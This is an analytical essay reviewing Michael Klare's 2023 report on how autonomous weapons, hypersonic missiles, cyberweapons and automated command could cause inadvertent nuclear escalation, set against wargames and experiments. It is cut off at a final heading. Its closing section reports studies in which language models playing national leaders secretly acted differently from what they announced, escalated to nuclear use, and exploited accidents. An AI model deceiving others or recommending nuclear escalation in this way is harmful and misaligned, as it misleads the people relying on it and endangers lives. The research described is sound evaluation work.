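# Michael Klare's 2023 report on emerging military technologies and nuclear instability

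## The report and the ideas it relies on

The term "emerging technologies" usually refers to a loose group of inventions, including artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons, that armed forces are only beginning to use. In February 2023 the Arms Control Association, a policy group in Washington, published Michael Klare's *Assessing the Dangers*, a report on how these inventions could affect the nuclear balance between the United States, Russia and China. Klare (2023) argues that they could turn a conventional war among those powers into a nuclear war that no government intended. He proposes a series of restraints that begins with public education and ends with treaties.

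### Author, publisher and method

Klare wrote the report as an advocate of arms control, and he is a scholar of defence policy rather than an engineer. He held a professorship in peace and world security studies, shared among five institutions in Massachusetts, from 1985 to 2018, and has written 15 books. Earlier, he directed a programme on militarism and disarmament at the Institute for Policy Studies in Washington, according to WGBH's *Michael T. Klare*. He is a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association and sits on its board, according to the association's *Michael Klare, Board Secretary and Senior Visiting Fellow*. The group began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and became independent a year later, according to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. It is nonpartisan and gives its purpose as promoting "public understanding of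 and support for effective arms control policies".

Its six chapters update articles from the group's journal, *Arms Control Today*. An overview came first, in December 2018. Articles on autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattack followed during 2019, and one on automated nuclear command in April 2020. The last, *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020), appeared that December. For the 2023 version, Klare added newer budgets, the war in Ukraine and the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. The core argument barely changed. The December 2020 article already describes the four routes to nuclear war in much the same terms as the closing chapter of the 2023 report, so Klare used the war in Ukraine to illustrate a theory he already had.

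The European Leadership Network and the Samuel Rubin Foundation paid for the research. Klare worked mainly from published sources. For a companion study from the same project, in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, his colleague Shannon Bugos (2023) drew on five online workshops, each with 12 to 20 former officials, policy experts and technical experts, who spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them.

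### The general's exception

The preface opens with a question Klare asked Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan at a Georgetown University conference in September 2019. Shanahan then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office charged with bringing AI into the armed forces, and had just spent half an hour describing AI's benefits. Klare asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan answered that nobody was a stronger proponent of military AI, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

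Klare sees the reply as part of a wider pattern, in which officials feel both enthusiasm and alarm but give far less attention to the alarm. His other example is the AI commission's final report. Most of its 756 pages cover how to get the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, and by Klare's count four cover steps to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. He wants to "balance the scales" by setting out the likely downsides. He does not deny that the technologies may have military benefits, but he leaves those for others to describe.

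That choice is a limitation, because some of the benefits affect nuclear risk itself. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on strategic stability in the *Texas National Security Review* lists several. Satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis, well-defended networks let them communicate reliably with their forces, and accurate long-range conventional missiles give them a way to respond without using nuclear weapons. Judging the net effect requires weighing these benefits against the dangers Klare describes.

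The preface also leaves out part of what Shanahan told the conference. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), an independent account of the event, confirms his caution. Asked about a recent proposal for an American "dead hand", a system that could order a nuclear launch without human leaders, he answered, "No. We do not." But he also disliked the phrase "arms control" for AI, which he called largely a commercial technology, and preferred to start with international rules and norms. His remarks therefore support Klare's diagnosis but offer little support for treaties, the most far-reaching part of Klare's remedy.

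His view has since developed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for Klare's journal, Shanahan (2025) still insists that only humans must decide on a launch. He finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. He worries more about AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis, where it may shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. He also lists arms control dialogues among the places where governments might discuss the problem.

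Klare complained that the press and Congress had focused on the promise of these technologies and neglected the risks. Coverage of his report mostly repeated his warnings. DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns* summarized the report at length, with the Pentagon's work on responsible AI as context, but quoted no outside expert on the scenarios. Klare had written that the United States, China and Russia would all find agreement difficult, but DefenseScoop reported that China and Russia would be very unlikely to accept formal limits even if the United States were willing. *Hi-Tech Military Weapons Breed New Danger*, by Brett Wilkins for the progressive news site Common Dreams, opened with a "potentially existential threat".

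### Four technologies and a race

Klare selected four technologies:

- autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action
- hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way
- cyberweapons
- automated command systems, which sort battlefield data and suggest responses to commanders

Klare chose these four technologies because each could threaten both strategic stability and human control, and because they are the closest to use in combat. He discusses AI separately because it plays a part in the design or use of the others. The selection is a matter of judgement. Bugos, working on the same project, covered six capabilities, including anti-satellite weapons, which have no chapter in Klare's report.

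Klare cites the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2023 to show how seriously it takes emerging military technologies. The Pentagon asked for $4.7 billion for hypersonic weapons, 24 per cent more than the year before, $3.0 billion for unmanned air and sea vehicles, and $1.1 billion for core AI research. The largest figure, $11.1 billion, was for cybersecurity operations. Klare does not divide that sum between defending networks and attacking them, so it is a poor measure of spending on cyberweapons.

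Klare argues that rivalry is driving these weapons into service before anyone has worked out the risks, or even the purpose. His best evidence concerns hypersonic missiles. In 2020 Maj. Gen. Mark Weatherington, who commanded the Air Force's global strike operations centre, was still asking in public, "How are we going to employ hypersonic weapons?" Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, said that the United States needed them to match its adversaries. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, said in 2021 that he had not seen all the analysis behind the programme. The armed forces were then trying to field at least eight such weapons by the middle of the decade.

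These are damaging admissions from people in charge of the programmes. But they come from one side, and Klare himself observes that American officials cite Chinese and Russian progress to win support for their own projects. Those officials may have other motives for wanting the weapons. Klare also accepts that the three countries began with different aims. Russia and China wanted warheads that could get past American missile defences after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, while the United States came to want conventional missiles for regional wars. His evidence supports the narrower claim that rivalry sped up programmes the countries already had other reasons to pursue.

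### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, are fighting over an island with conventional weapons. Red has a large radar on its coast that guides its air defences and would also give early warning of a nuclear attack. Blue wants to disable the radar so that its aircraft can reach the island.

At this point the two sides still have strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis or a conventional war. It depends on their second-strike forces, the weapons on submarines and mobile launchers meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. As long as Red trusts that enough of its launchers would survive, neither side has a reason to fire early. Klare concedes that strategic stability has no accepted formal definition. The glossary, which Bugos wrote, adds that neither side has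 any incentive to build up its nuclear forces, but Klare's scenarios rely on the narrower definition.

The firebreak is the barrier of treaties, habits and clear distinctions that separates a conventional war, like the one over the island, from a nuclear war. For Blue and Red it might include a hotline between the capitals, and Red's ability to tell an air raid from a nuclear strike. Klare thinks the real firebreak is narrowing. He points to new low-yield nuclear warheads, conventional weapons that can now threaten targets of nuclear importance, and the loss of Cold War agreements such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019.

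Red's nuclear command, control and communications network, or NC3, warns of attack and carries launch orders. It runs from Red's radar through satellites, computers and command posts to the launcher crews. Such networks are large. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary military systems feed into the network or could.

The radar is a case of entanglement because it serves both the air defences and the nuclear forces. James Acton, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, uses this term for the sharing or mixing of nuclear and conventional forces and command systems, so that an attack on one can hit or seem to threaten the other. States entangle their systems because one network is cheaper and more convenient than two.

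Suppose Blue fires a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Red sees it coming but cannot tell which kind is on board, a problem called warhead ambiguity. Even if Red knows the warhead is conventional, it still cannot tell whether Blue means to blind its air defences or its nuclear warning system. This uncertainty over whether its conventional or its nuclear forces are the target is called target ambiguity. The American hypersonic programmes in Klare's tables are all conventional, which would remove warhead ambiguity if an enemy believed it. Target ambiguity would remain as long as the missiles were aimed at entangled radars and command posts.

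### From a conventional strike to a nuclear launch

Most of Klare's scenarios continue the example in the same way. Blue destroys the radar. Red's leaders now have only minutes to decide and less information than before, and they mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear first strike. Fearing that their launchers will be hit next, they fire while they still can. This is inadvertent escalation, a move to a higher level of war caused by an action that was not meant to cause it.

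Autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons mainly change the first strike, which could be a swarm of drones, a salvo of missiles or malicious code. The danger from automated command comes later, when somebody has to interpret what has happened, because a machine may misread an ambiguous signal or recommend an extreme response. In at least one of Klare's cyber scenarios, countries instead attack each other's power grids and banks, and these attacks grow into open war.

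Klare's chain of events depends most on Red's decision to fire. He writes that no major power is likely to start a nuclear exchange with a principal adversary, since its own homeland would suffer catastrophic destruction. Red's leaders would therefore have to accept that destruction because they believed it was already coming. They could instead disperse their launchers or call Blue on the hotline, and the more secure Red's second-strike forces look, the better those options become. The *Introduction* describes a different danger, in which Blue expects Red to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and so might become more willing to attack Red's nuclear forces. Both possibilities weaken strategic stability, but they rest on opposite assumptions about how Red would behave.

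Klare has no data that could settle which guess is better. His roughly 200 endnotes cite budget requests, doctrine, speeches and testimony, press reports, and other analysts' work. The official documents are solid evidence of what armed forces are buying and how they say they intend to use it. The steps after the first strike come almost entirely from analysts' scenarios, and agreement among several analysts that a scenario is plausible doesn't count as observing it. Klare acknowledges the uncertainty about escalation from cyberattacks, writing, "None of this can be predicted in advance."

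This material can show how each step on a path to nuclear war could lead to the next, but not how often a war would follow that path. If Blue has already struck an entangled target, the war turns nuclear if Red notices that its nuclear forces may be at risk, concludes that a nuclear strike has begun, and fires. Klare does not estimate the probability of any of these three steps. If each had a 50% chance once the previous one had occurred, one in eight such wars would turn nuclear, but if each had a 10% chance, only one in a thousand would.

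## How each technology could lead to nuclear use

### Autonomous weapons

Klare's chapter on autonomous weapons is 12 pages long, but only two paragraphs and one passing question explain how these weapons could lead to nuclear war. Most of the chapter lists American, Russian and Chinese drones or discusses the laws of war, mainly the rules of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to spare the civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Klare doubts that a machine could apply either rule where fighters hide rocket launchers under tarpaulins on ordinary pickup trucks. That is a strong argument against sending armed robots into cities, but shooting at the wrong truck would not make a nuclear launch more likely.

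Drones that lose contact with their controllers might lead to nuclear use. Suppose an uncrewed ship or aircraft is carrying missiles near enemy territory when its radio link fails. Its software classifies the circumstances as warranting an attack, and it fires at a command centre far inland. The enemy cannot know that no human ordered the strike, so it retaliates heavily and the fighting escalates.

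This could happen only if someone built a drone that was allowed to fire after losing contact. Designers could just as easily make it hold fire or return home. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is loose enough to permit such a drone but does little to encourage one. Klare expects competition to weaken the policy. He cites Congressional Research Service analysts who wrote in 2018 that enemy weapons might compel the United States to build fully autonomous ones. However, they were writing about robotic ground vehicles, which are very different from a drone that can reach an inland command centre.

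Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, could threaten second-strike forces directly. Klare imagines a pack of uncrewed vessels trailing a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, whose captain launches the missiles rather than lose them. He does not explain where the captain would get the authority to fire or how the drones found the submarine, and he gives no figures for the drones' sensor range or endurance. Radio, which a swarm would normally use to coordinate, hardly travels under water. A disarming strike would also have to destroy nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, since a few survivors could still destroy many cities.

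Klare's other scenario could occur even if drone swarms don't work. A state that merely believes a rival may soon be able to find its launchers may keep more of its missiles ready to fire at short notice, which leaves less time to recognize a false alarm. This is the more plausible danger, because states can fear the technology before it works. But a worried state could instead build more launchers, use decoys or make its submarines quieter, and Klare cites no case in which drones have led a state to raise its alert level.

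### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles are most useful at the start of a war, before the enemy can move or hide its forces. Klare describes a clash between American and Chinese warships in the South China Sea, with signs that one or both sides are mobilizing. One side fires a barrage of hypersonic missiles at the other's ships and aircraft to keep them out of the larger battle it expects. The other side retaliates, and a skirmish that diplomats might have contained becomes a major war.

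The nuclear danger grows when the missiles are aimed at radars and command posts, where both warhead ambiguity and target ambiguity can arise. Klare thinks target ambiguity is worst when the target is a mobile missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The attacker may only want to protect its air bases from conventional strikes, while the owner considers the missile part of its nuclear retaliatory force.

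A conventional missile's design partly determines whether an enemy might mistake it for a nuclear one. Klare notes that Congress refused to fund conventional gliders on intercontinental missiles because of this risk. Yet the United States originally wanted long-range gliders partly to avoid such a mistake, according to *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023). All its long-range ballistic missiles carry nuclear warheads, so a conventional weapon with a different flight path seemed less likely to look like the start of a nuclear attack. This benefit is limited because a long-range glider still takes off on a large rocket and becomes distinctive only later in its flight.

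Klare makes the problem look worse with a number that cannot be right. He writes that a defender might have as little as five minutes, the time a hypersonic glide vehicle would take to cover 2,000 miles. The vehicle would have to travel at 24,000 miles per hour, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit (about 17,500 miles per hour).

The tables in the same chapter contradict the claim. They list China's DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glider, with a speed of Mach 5 to 10 and a range of 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres. Sound travels at roughly 0.3 kilometres per second at the heights where gliders fly, so Mach 5 is about 1.5 kilometres per second and Mach 10 about 3. A flight would therefore take between about 10 minutes (1,800 kilometres at Mach 10) and 28 minutes (2,500 kilometres at Mach 5).

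A detailed simulation gives a similar answer for a much faster weapon. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, based their model on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. They calculated its path from gravity, lift, drag and the curvature of the Earth. Their equation for the change in speed is

dv/dt = −(C<sub>d</sub>A/2m)ρv² − g sin γ

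where v is speed, m the glider's mass, A its effective cross-section, C<sub>d</sub> its drag coefficient, ρ the density of the air, g the acceleration due to gravity and γ the angle of flight above the horizontal. The first term is drag, which rises with the square of the speed. The modelled glider took 10.1 minutes to cover its first 3,100 kilometres, about 1,930 miles.

| Flight | Average speed (mph) | Time (minutes) |
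|---|---:|---:|
| 2,000 miles, as Klare claims | 24,000 | 5 |
| 2,000 miles at Mach 20, the lowest speed he lists for Russia's Avangard glider | 13,400 | 9 |
| 1,930 miles, modelled by Tracy and Wright | 11,400 | 10 |
| DF-17, shorter range at Mach 10 | 6,700 | 10 |
| DF-17, longer range at Mach 5 | 3,400 | 28 |

The glider's flight time is better compared with a ballistic missile's than with five minutes, because nuclear powers have faced ballistic missiles for decades. Tracy and Wright compared a glider and a ballistic warhead launched over intercontinental distances by the same type of rocket. The glider arrived modestly sooner than a warhead on an ordinary trajectory, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth. But it arrived later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and shorter but needs more energy. The glider also takes a short route, but air resistance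 slows it all the way. A glider that starts to glide at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres.

American and Russian satellites can see the heat of the launch rocket, even though the curve of the Earth hides the low-flying glider from ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres. The glider itself also becomes extremely hot. Tracy and Wright calculated that an older type of American satellite could see a typical glider for its first 19 minutes of gliding, about three-quarters of its glide range. A newer type could probably follow almost the whole glide. By the time the glider faded from view, it would be too slow to threaten more than an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A country without such satellites would lose far more warning time, and in 2021 China was reportedly still developing its own.

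Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, a glider that last flew in 2011, was a good model for newer weapons, and pointed out that the calculations do not apply to hypersonic cruise missiles, which have engines. Better gliders would change the results. But Wright and Tracy later estimated that the glider the US Army and Navy are developing together generates less lift relative to its drag than the HTV-2 did, so the original model may overstate the new glider's performance.

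Wright and Tracy also studied ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres, which matter more for the regional wars Klare has in mind. Manoeuvrable warheads on ballistic missiles often performed as well as hypersonic gliders or better, and could arrive sooner. Wright and Tracy give the DF-17 a reported range of only 1,200 kilometres, which it would cover in about 7 to 13 minutes at Mach 5 to 10. Defenders near the front therefore have very little time, as Klare fears, but ordinary ballistic missiles already leave them about as little.

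Some gliders may reduce the risk of nuclear war. Russia built Avangard so that missiles that survived an American first strike could get past American defences. If Moscow trusts Avangard to do this, it has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Klare describes this motive, and a similar one in China, but doesn't count it in favour of stability. The benefit may be small, because decoys could also defeat America's long-range interceptors, as Wright and Tracy note. The benefit also doesn't extend to Russia's shorter-range Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles, whose likely targets include missile defences, aircraft carriers and command posts.

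### Cyberattack

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the Trump administration said the "non-nuclear strategic attacks" it wanted to deter could now include attacks on NC3. Klare takes this to mean that a Russian cyberattack on those networks would justify a nuclear reply. The review is less definite, since it calls for the president to have "limited and graduated options", which permits a nuclear reply without promising one. The threat may discourage sabotage, but it also makes spying more dangerous, because an intruder who only wants information may look much like one preparing an attack, and the victim would have to guess which it was during a crisis.

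Klare sets out five ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear war. The one he considers possibly the most dangerous begins with an attack on command networks in the opening hours of a conflict. Modern forces cannot track the enemy or direct their own units without these networks, so each side has a strong reason to strike them first. The victim, now less able to see what is happening, expects missiles to follow. It raises its nuclear alert level and, in the worst case, launches nuclear weapons in response to an ambiguous signal. Klare draws here on a 2017 paper by James Miller and Richard Fontaine, who also saw a possibility that the victim might back down. The prospect of such an easy victory is also dangerous because it makes the first attack more tempting.

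Hidden malware could do harm even if nobody ever activates it. If leaders suspect that someone has tampered with their weapons or warning systems, they may lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and misread a confusing signal as an attack. This danger begins only when the malware is discovered or rumoured to exist. The effect of such doubt is hard to predict, because it could also give a president a reason to disbelieve warning computers when they report incoming missiles.

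Entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, requires the fewest mistakes by the attacker. Blue breaks into a network that directs Red's aircraft and ships, unaware or unconcerned that it also carries nuclear orders. Red detects the intrusion but cannot tell whether Blue is targeting conventional or nuclear command. Unlike a missile, the code leaves no impact site that shows its intended target, and it may spread beyond the intended machines. The likelihood of this scenario depends on how much the two command systems share, which governments keep secret.

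Attacks on civilian infrastructure could also lead to nuclear use. One country might shut down part of another's power grid, and the victim might respond by attacking the first country's energy and financial systems. The damage could mount until one side bombs a military target, and the war could then turn nuclear. Each retaliation is plausible, but this path has more steps than the others, and leaders could stop at any of them.

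A terrorist group or a proxy state could plant a false warning of a missile launch to try to start a war between others. The attacker would have to break into some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the false signal might not match data from other sensors. Klare gives this scenario only a sentence or two and offers no evidence that any such group could do this.

### Automated command

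Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its armed services in one network. AI would sort the data, identify targets and recommend a weapon for each. In a September 2020 test, computers interpreted the sensor data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

Klare has good evidence that the Pentagon intends to link this network to NC3. Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 "will operate in significant elements of JADC2", though some parts would have to stay separate. Adm. Charles Richard, who led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2022 that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

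The effects of the link are less certain. Klare suggests that data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into the nuclear warning system, make the nuclear threat look greater and raise the alert level. But the same data could also reduce alarm, because an officer who can see that a missile salvo fits the pattern of a conventional air campaign is less likely to mistake it for a nuclear first strike.

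Klare has three main reasons to expect that relying on the machines will lead to mistakes. First, nuclear weapons have been used in war only against Japan in 1945, so nobody has real data to train a system to recognize an imminent nuclear attack. Developers can use simulations, but those are built on their designers' guesses about how leaders behave. Second, machines interpret context poorly and may be unable to tell a routine troop rotation from preparations for an attack. Third, a president with minutes to decide may accept the computer's advice rather than question it, a tendency called automation bias.

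Klare's example of the judgement a machine would lack is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who received an electronic warning in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way. He waited, then told his superiors that he believed it was a computer error, and he was right. Klare concludes that machines are "not capable of such doubts or hesitations". This goes too far, since engineers can program a system to report its uncertainty or to wait for a second sensor to confirm the first. But they can do so only for the errors they foresee, and Petrov's judgement was useful because the designers of his system had missed one. His case also shows that automation bias is not inevitable, although another officer might have trusted the warning.

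The Soviet Union automated part of its command system because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. In Klare's account, if the system, called Perimeter, detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with Moscow, it alerted human launch officers who already had authority to retaliate. Russian media report that it still operates and now uses some form of AI. Klare treats it as an early step towards handing the launch decision to machines. It could also have made Soviet leaders more patient, because they did not have to launch on an uncertain warning to ensure retaliation.

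Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further in the 2019 article that prompted Shanahan's "No". As Klare quotes them, new weapons have reduced the time between warning and impact so much that the existing NC3 system "may not act rapidly enough". They suggested that the United States might need an AI system, with responses decided in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". The argument has some logic, since an enemy that believes it can destroy the American leadership before anyone gives an order may be tempted to try, and an automatic response would remove that temptation.

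But the proposal replaces the risk of acting too late with the risk of acting on a false alarm, and it exaggerates the first risk. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack if someone with the authority to order it survives. Tracy and Wright's results also weaken the claim that gliders have sharply reduced warning time over intercontinental distances. Klare rejects the proposal, but he accepts much of its premise by repeating his five-minute figure in this chapter.

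Automated systems on both sides could together create a danger that neither would pose alone. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell by about a tenth within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. In a flash war, one country's computers misread a movement by the other's forces and order precautions. The other country's computers detect these and respond in kind, and the exchange escalates to a nuclear launch. The comparison holds only if the military systems can act without human approval, as trading programs can. Moving missile launchers takes far longer than selling shares, so people would have some time to intervene. Cyberweapons and automated air defences fit the comparison better because they act in seconds.

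Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that the idea was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses of AI, including defending NC3 against cyberattack, which could make some of Klare's cyber scenarios less likely. AI has spread faster in planning and intelligence analysis, and American forces used it for both in recent operations in Iran.

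### Technology and the decisions around it

Several scholars doubt that the technology alone determines whether nuclear stability is undermined. Matthew Kroenig describes "an emerging conventional wisdom" that new technology may upset stability by putting the survival of nuclear forces in doubt. Klare's swarm scenario is a clear example of this view. Yet Chyba (2020), whose essay *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* Klare cites for that scenario, argues that new technologies may either threaten or enhance stability. He judges each one by how fast it is advancing and spreading, how it affects deterrence and defence, and how directly it affects decisions in a crisis.

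Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, argues that some uses of new technology may strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. She thinks this is more likely if arms control accompanies the technology's spread and limits weapons' capabilities rather than their numbers.

The radar in the example of Blue and Red supports their point. Blue could destroy it with an ordinary cruise missile or a bomb from a piloted aircraft, and Red would be just as unsure which of the radar's functions Blue meant to attack. A hypersonic missile would give Red less time to think than a cruise missile, and a cyberattack would make it harder to know who was responsible. But the uncertainty about Blue's aim comes from Red's decision to use one radar for two purposes and from Blue's plan to attack it early. Klare recognizes this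 when he writes that all three powers have doctrines that emphasize early non-nuclear strikes on radars, missile batteries and command centres. They could change those doctrines without giving up any of the new weapons.

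## What wargames, experiments and real attacks show

### A wargame with 580 players

Most of Klare's scenarios end with frightened leaders launching nuclear weapons because they expect to lose them. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested a version of that fear in a wargame and published the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), six months after Klare's report. Their article covers 115 teams and 580 players, who played at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and online.

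Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and then seizes the region. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups, one with a cyberweapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, one with a matching weakness in its own NC3, one with both and one with neither. The briefings described the weapon and an attack on the weakness in nearly identical terms, as likely to work but for an unknown time.

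No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. All of them had the cyberweapon.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the cyberweapon, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

The teams with only a weakness did almost the opposite of what Klare's scenarios predict. They were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and about half their players said the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some players doubted their weapons would work at all.

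In the game, confidence in cyberweapons was more dangerous than fear of them. Over 30% of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces in that scenario, 20 relied on the cyberweapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four didn't use it. This supports Klare's claim that each side would have a strong reason to attack the other's command networks early. It doesn't support his claim that the victim would then panic, but the game hardly tested that, because the teams were only told that their network was vulnerable and never had to deal with it failing.

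Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the weakness by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under such a plan, a cyberattack could start a nuclear war even if the country's leaders stayed calm, because they had made the decision in advance.

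The teams faced no live opponent, so nobody had to respond to a counterattack. The researchers made the cyberweapon deliberately extreme, and they say such a weapon would be unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralized network with little backup. Only 16% of the players called themselves nuclear experts, and the result on nuclear use is based on about ten teams at most. Even so, the game is better evidence on this point than most of what Klare could cite. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider complains that too much writing on the subject relies on "unfounded hypotheses" about how leaders would react.

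### Trust in machines

Earlier research gives mixed support to Klare's worry about automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people can trust AI too much, but that they also grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise.

Horowitz and Kahn tested who trusts machines too much by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security theme. Participants had help from a human or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the helper's supposed competence also affected the results.

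Many political leaders probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group most prone to automation bias. But the participants were ordinary adults, and no lives depended on their answers. A president would have advisers in the room and far more reason to doubt the machine. The experiment can therefore show that automation bias is common and depends on how much people know about AI, but not how often a leader would approve a launch because a computer recommended it.

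Military accidents come closer to the conditions in a warning centre. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes US Army and Navy air defence incidents among its case studies, and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can identify and engage targets automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Much like the officers who watch for nuclear missiles, the crews were trained, had very little time and had real lives at stake. But they had only seconds to act and could fire on their own authority, which warning officers normally cannot.

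### Language models as leaders and as advisers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had only just reached the public when Klare's report appeared. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several of them run fictional countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

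Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) went further and made nuclear war the subject of the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

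At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three times, a player reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This seems to fit Klare's concern about short decision times, but Payne's deadline was the turn on which the game would end and the losing side would be stuck with its losses. It did not give the model only a few minutes to interpret a warning. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, which may explain some of the change.

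The simulated accidents are closer to Klare's theory. They happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, on the assumption that the opponent would think them reckless. Klare doesn't consider that a government that has escalated by mistake may decide not to admit it.

Payne's models played leaders, a very different role from that of the decision aids Klare describes, which only advise an officer and fail mainly by misreading a signal. The models had a rival to beat and a reputation to protect, and they made the final decisions. Some of their instructions also encouraged boldness, such as a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne's models are useful for studying how a machine reasons about a crisis, but they provide little evidence about whether an officer would follow a machine's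 advice.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to Klare's subject by asking eight models for recommendations. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every model each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of its answers and threatening it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

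The two results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two players together. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The remaining gap up to 95% must come from other differences, such as the models tested, the wording of the instructions and the presence of an opponent that retaliates.

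For a decision aid, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could get very different advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

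Neither study gave the same scenarios to human experts, so we can't tell from them whether people would have been more restrained. Jensen and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which ruled out answers such as asking for more information. The results may not carry over to other languages either. Touchent (2026) notes in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that all of Payne's games were in English, and that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

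### What experts expect

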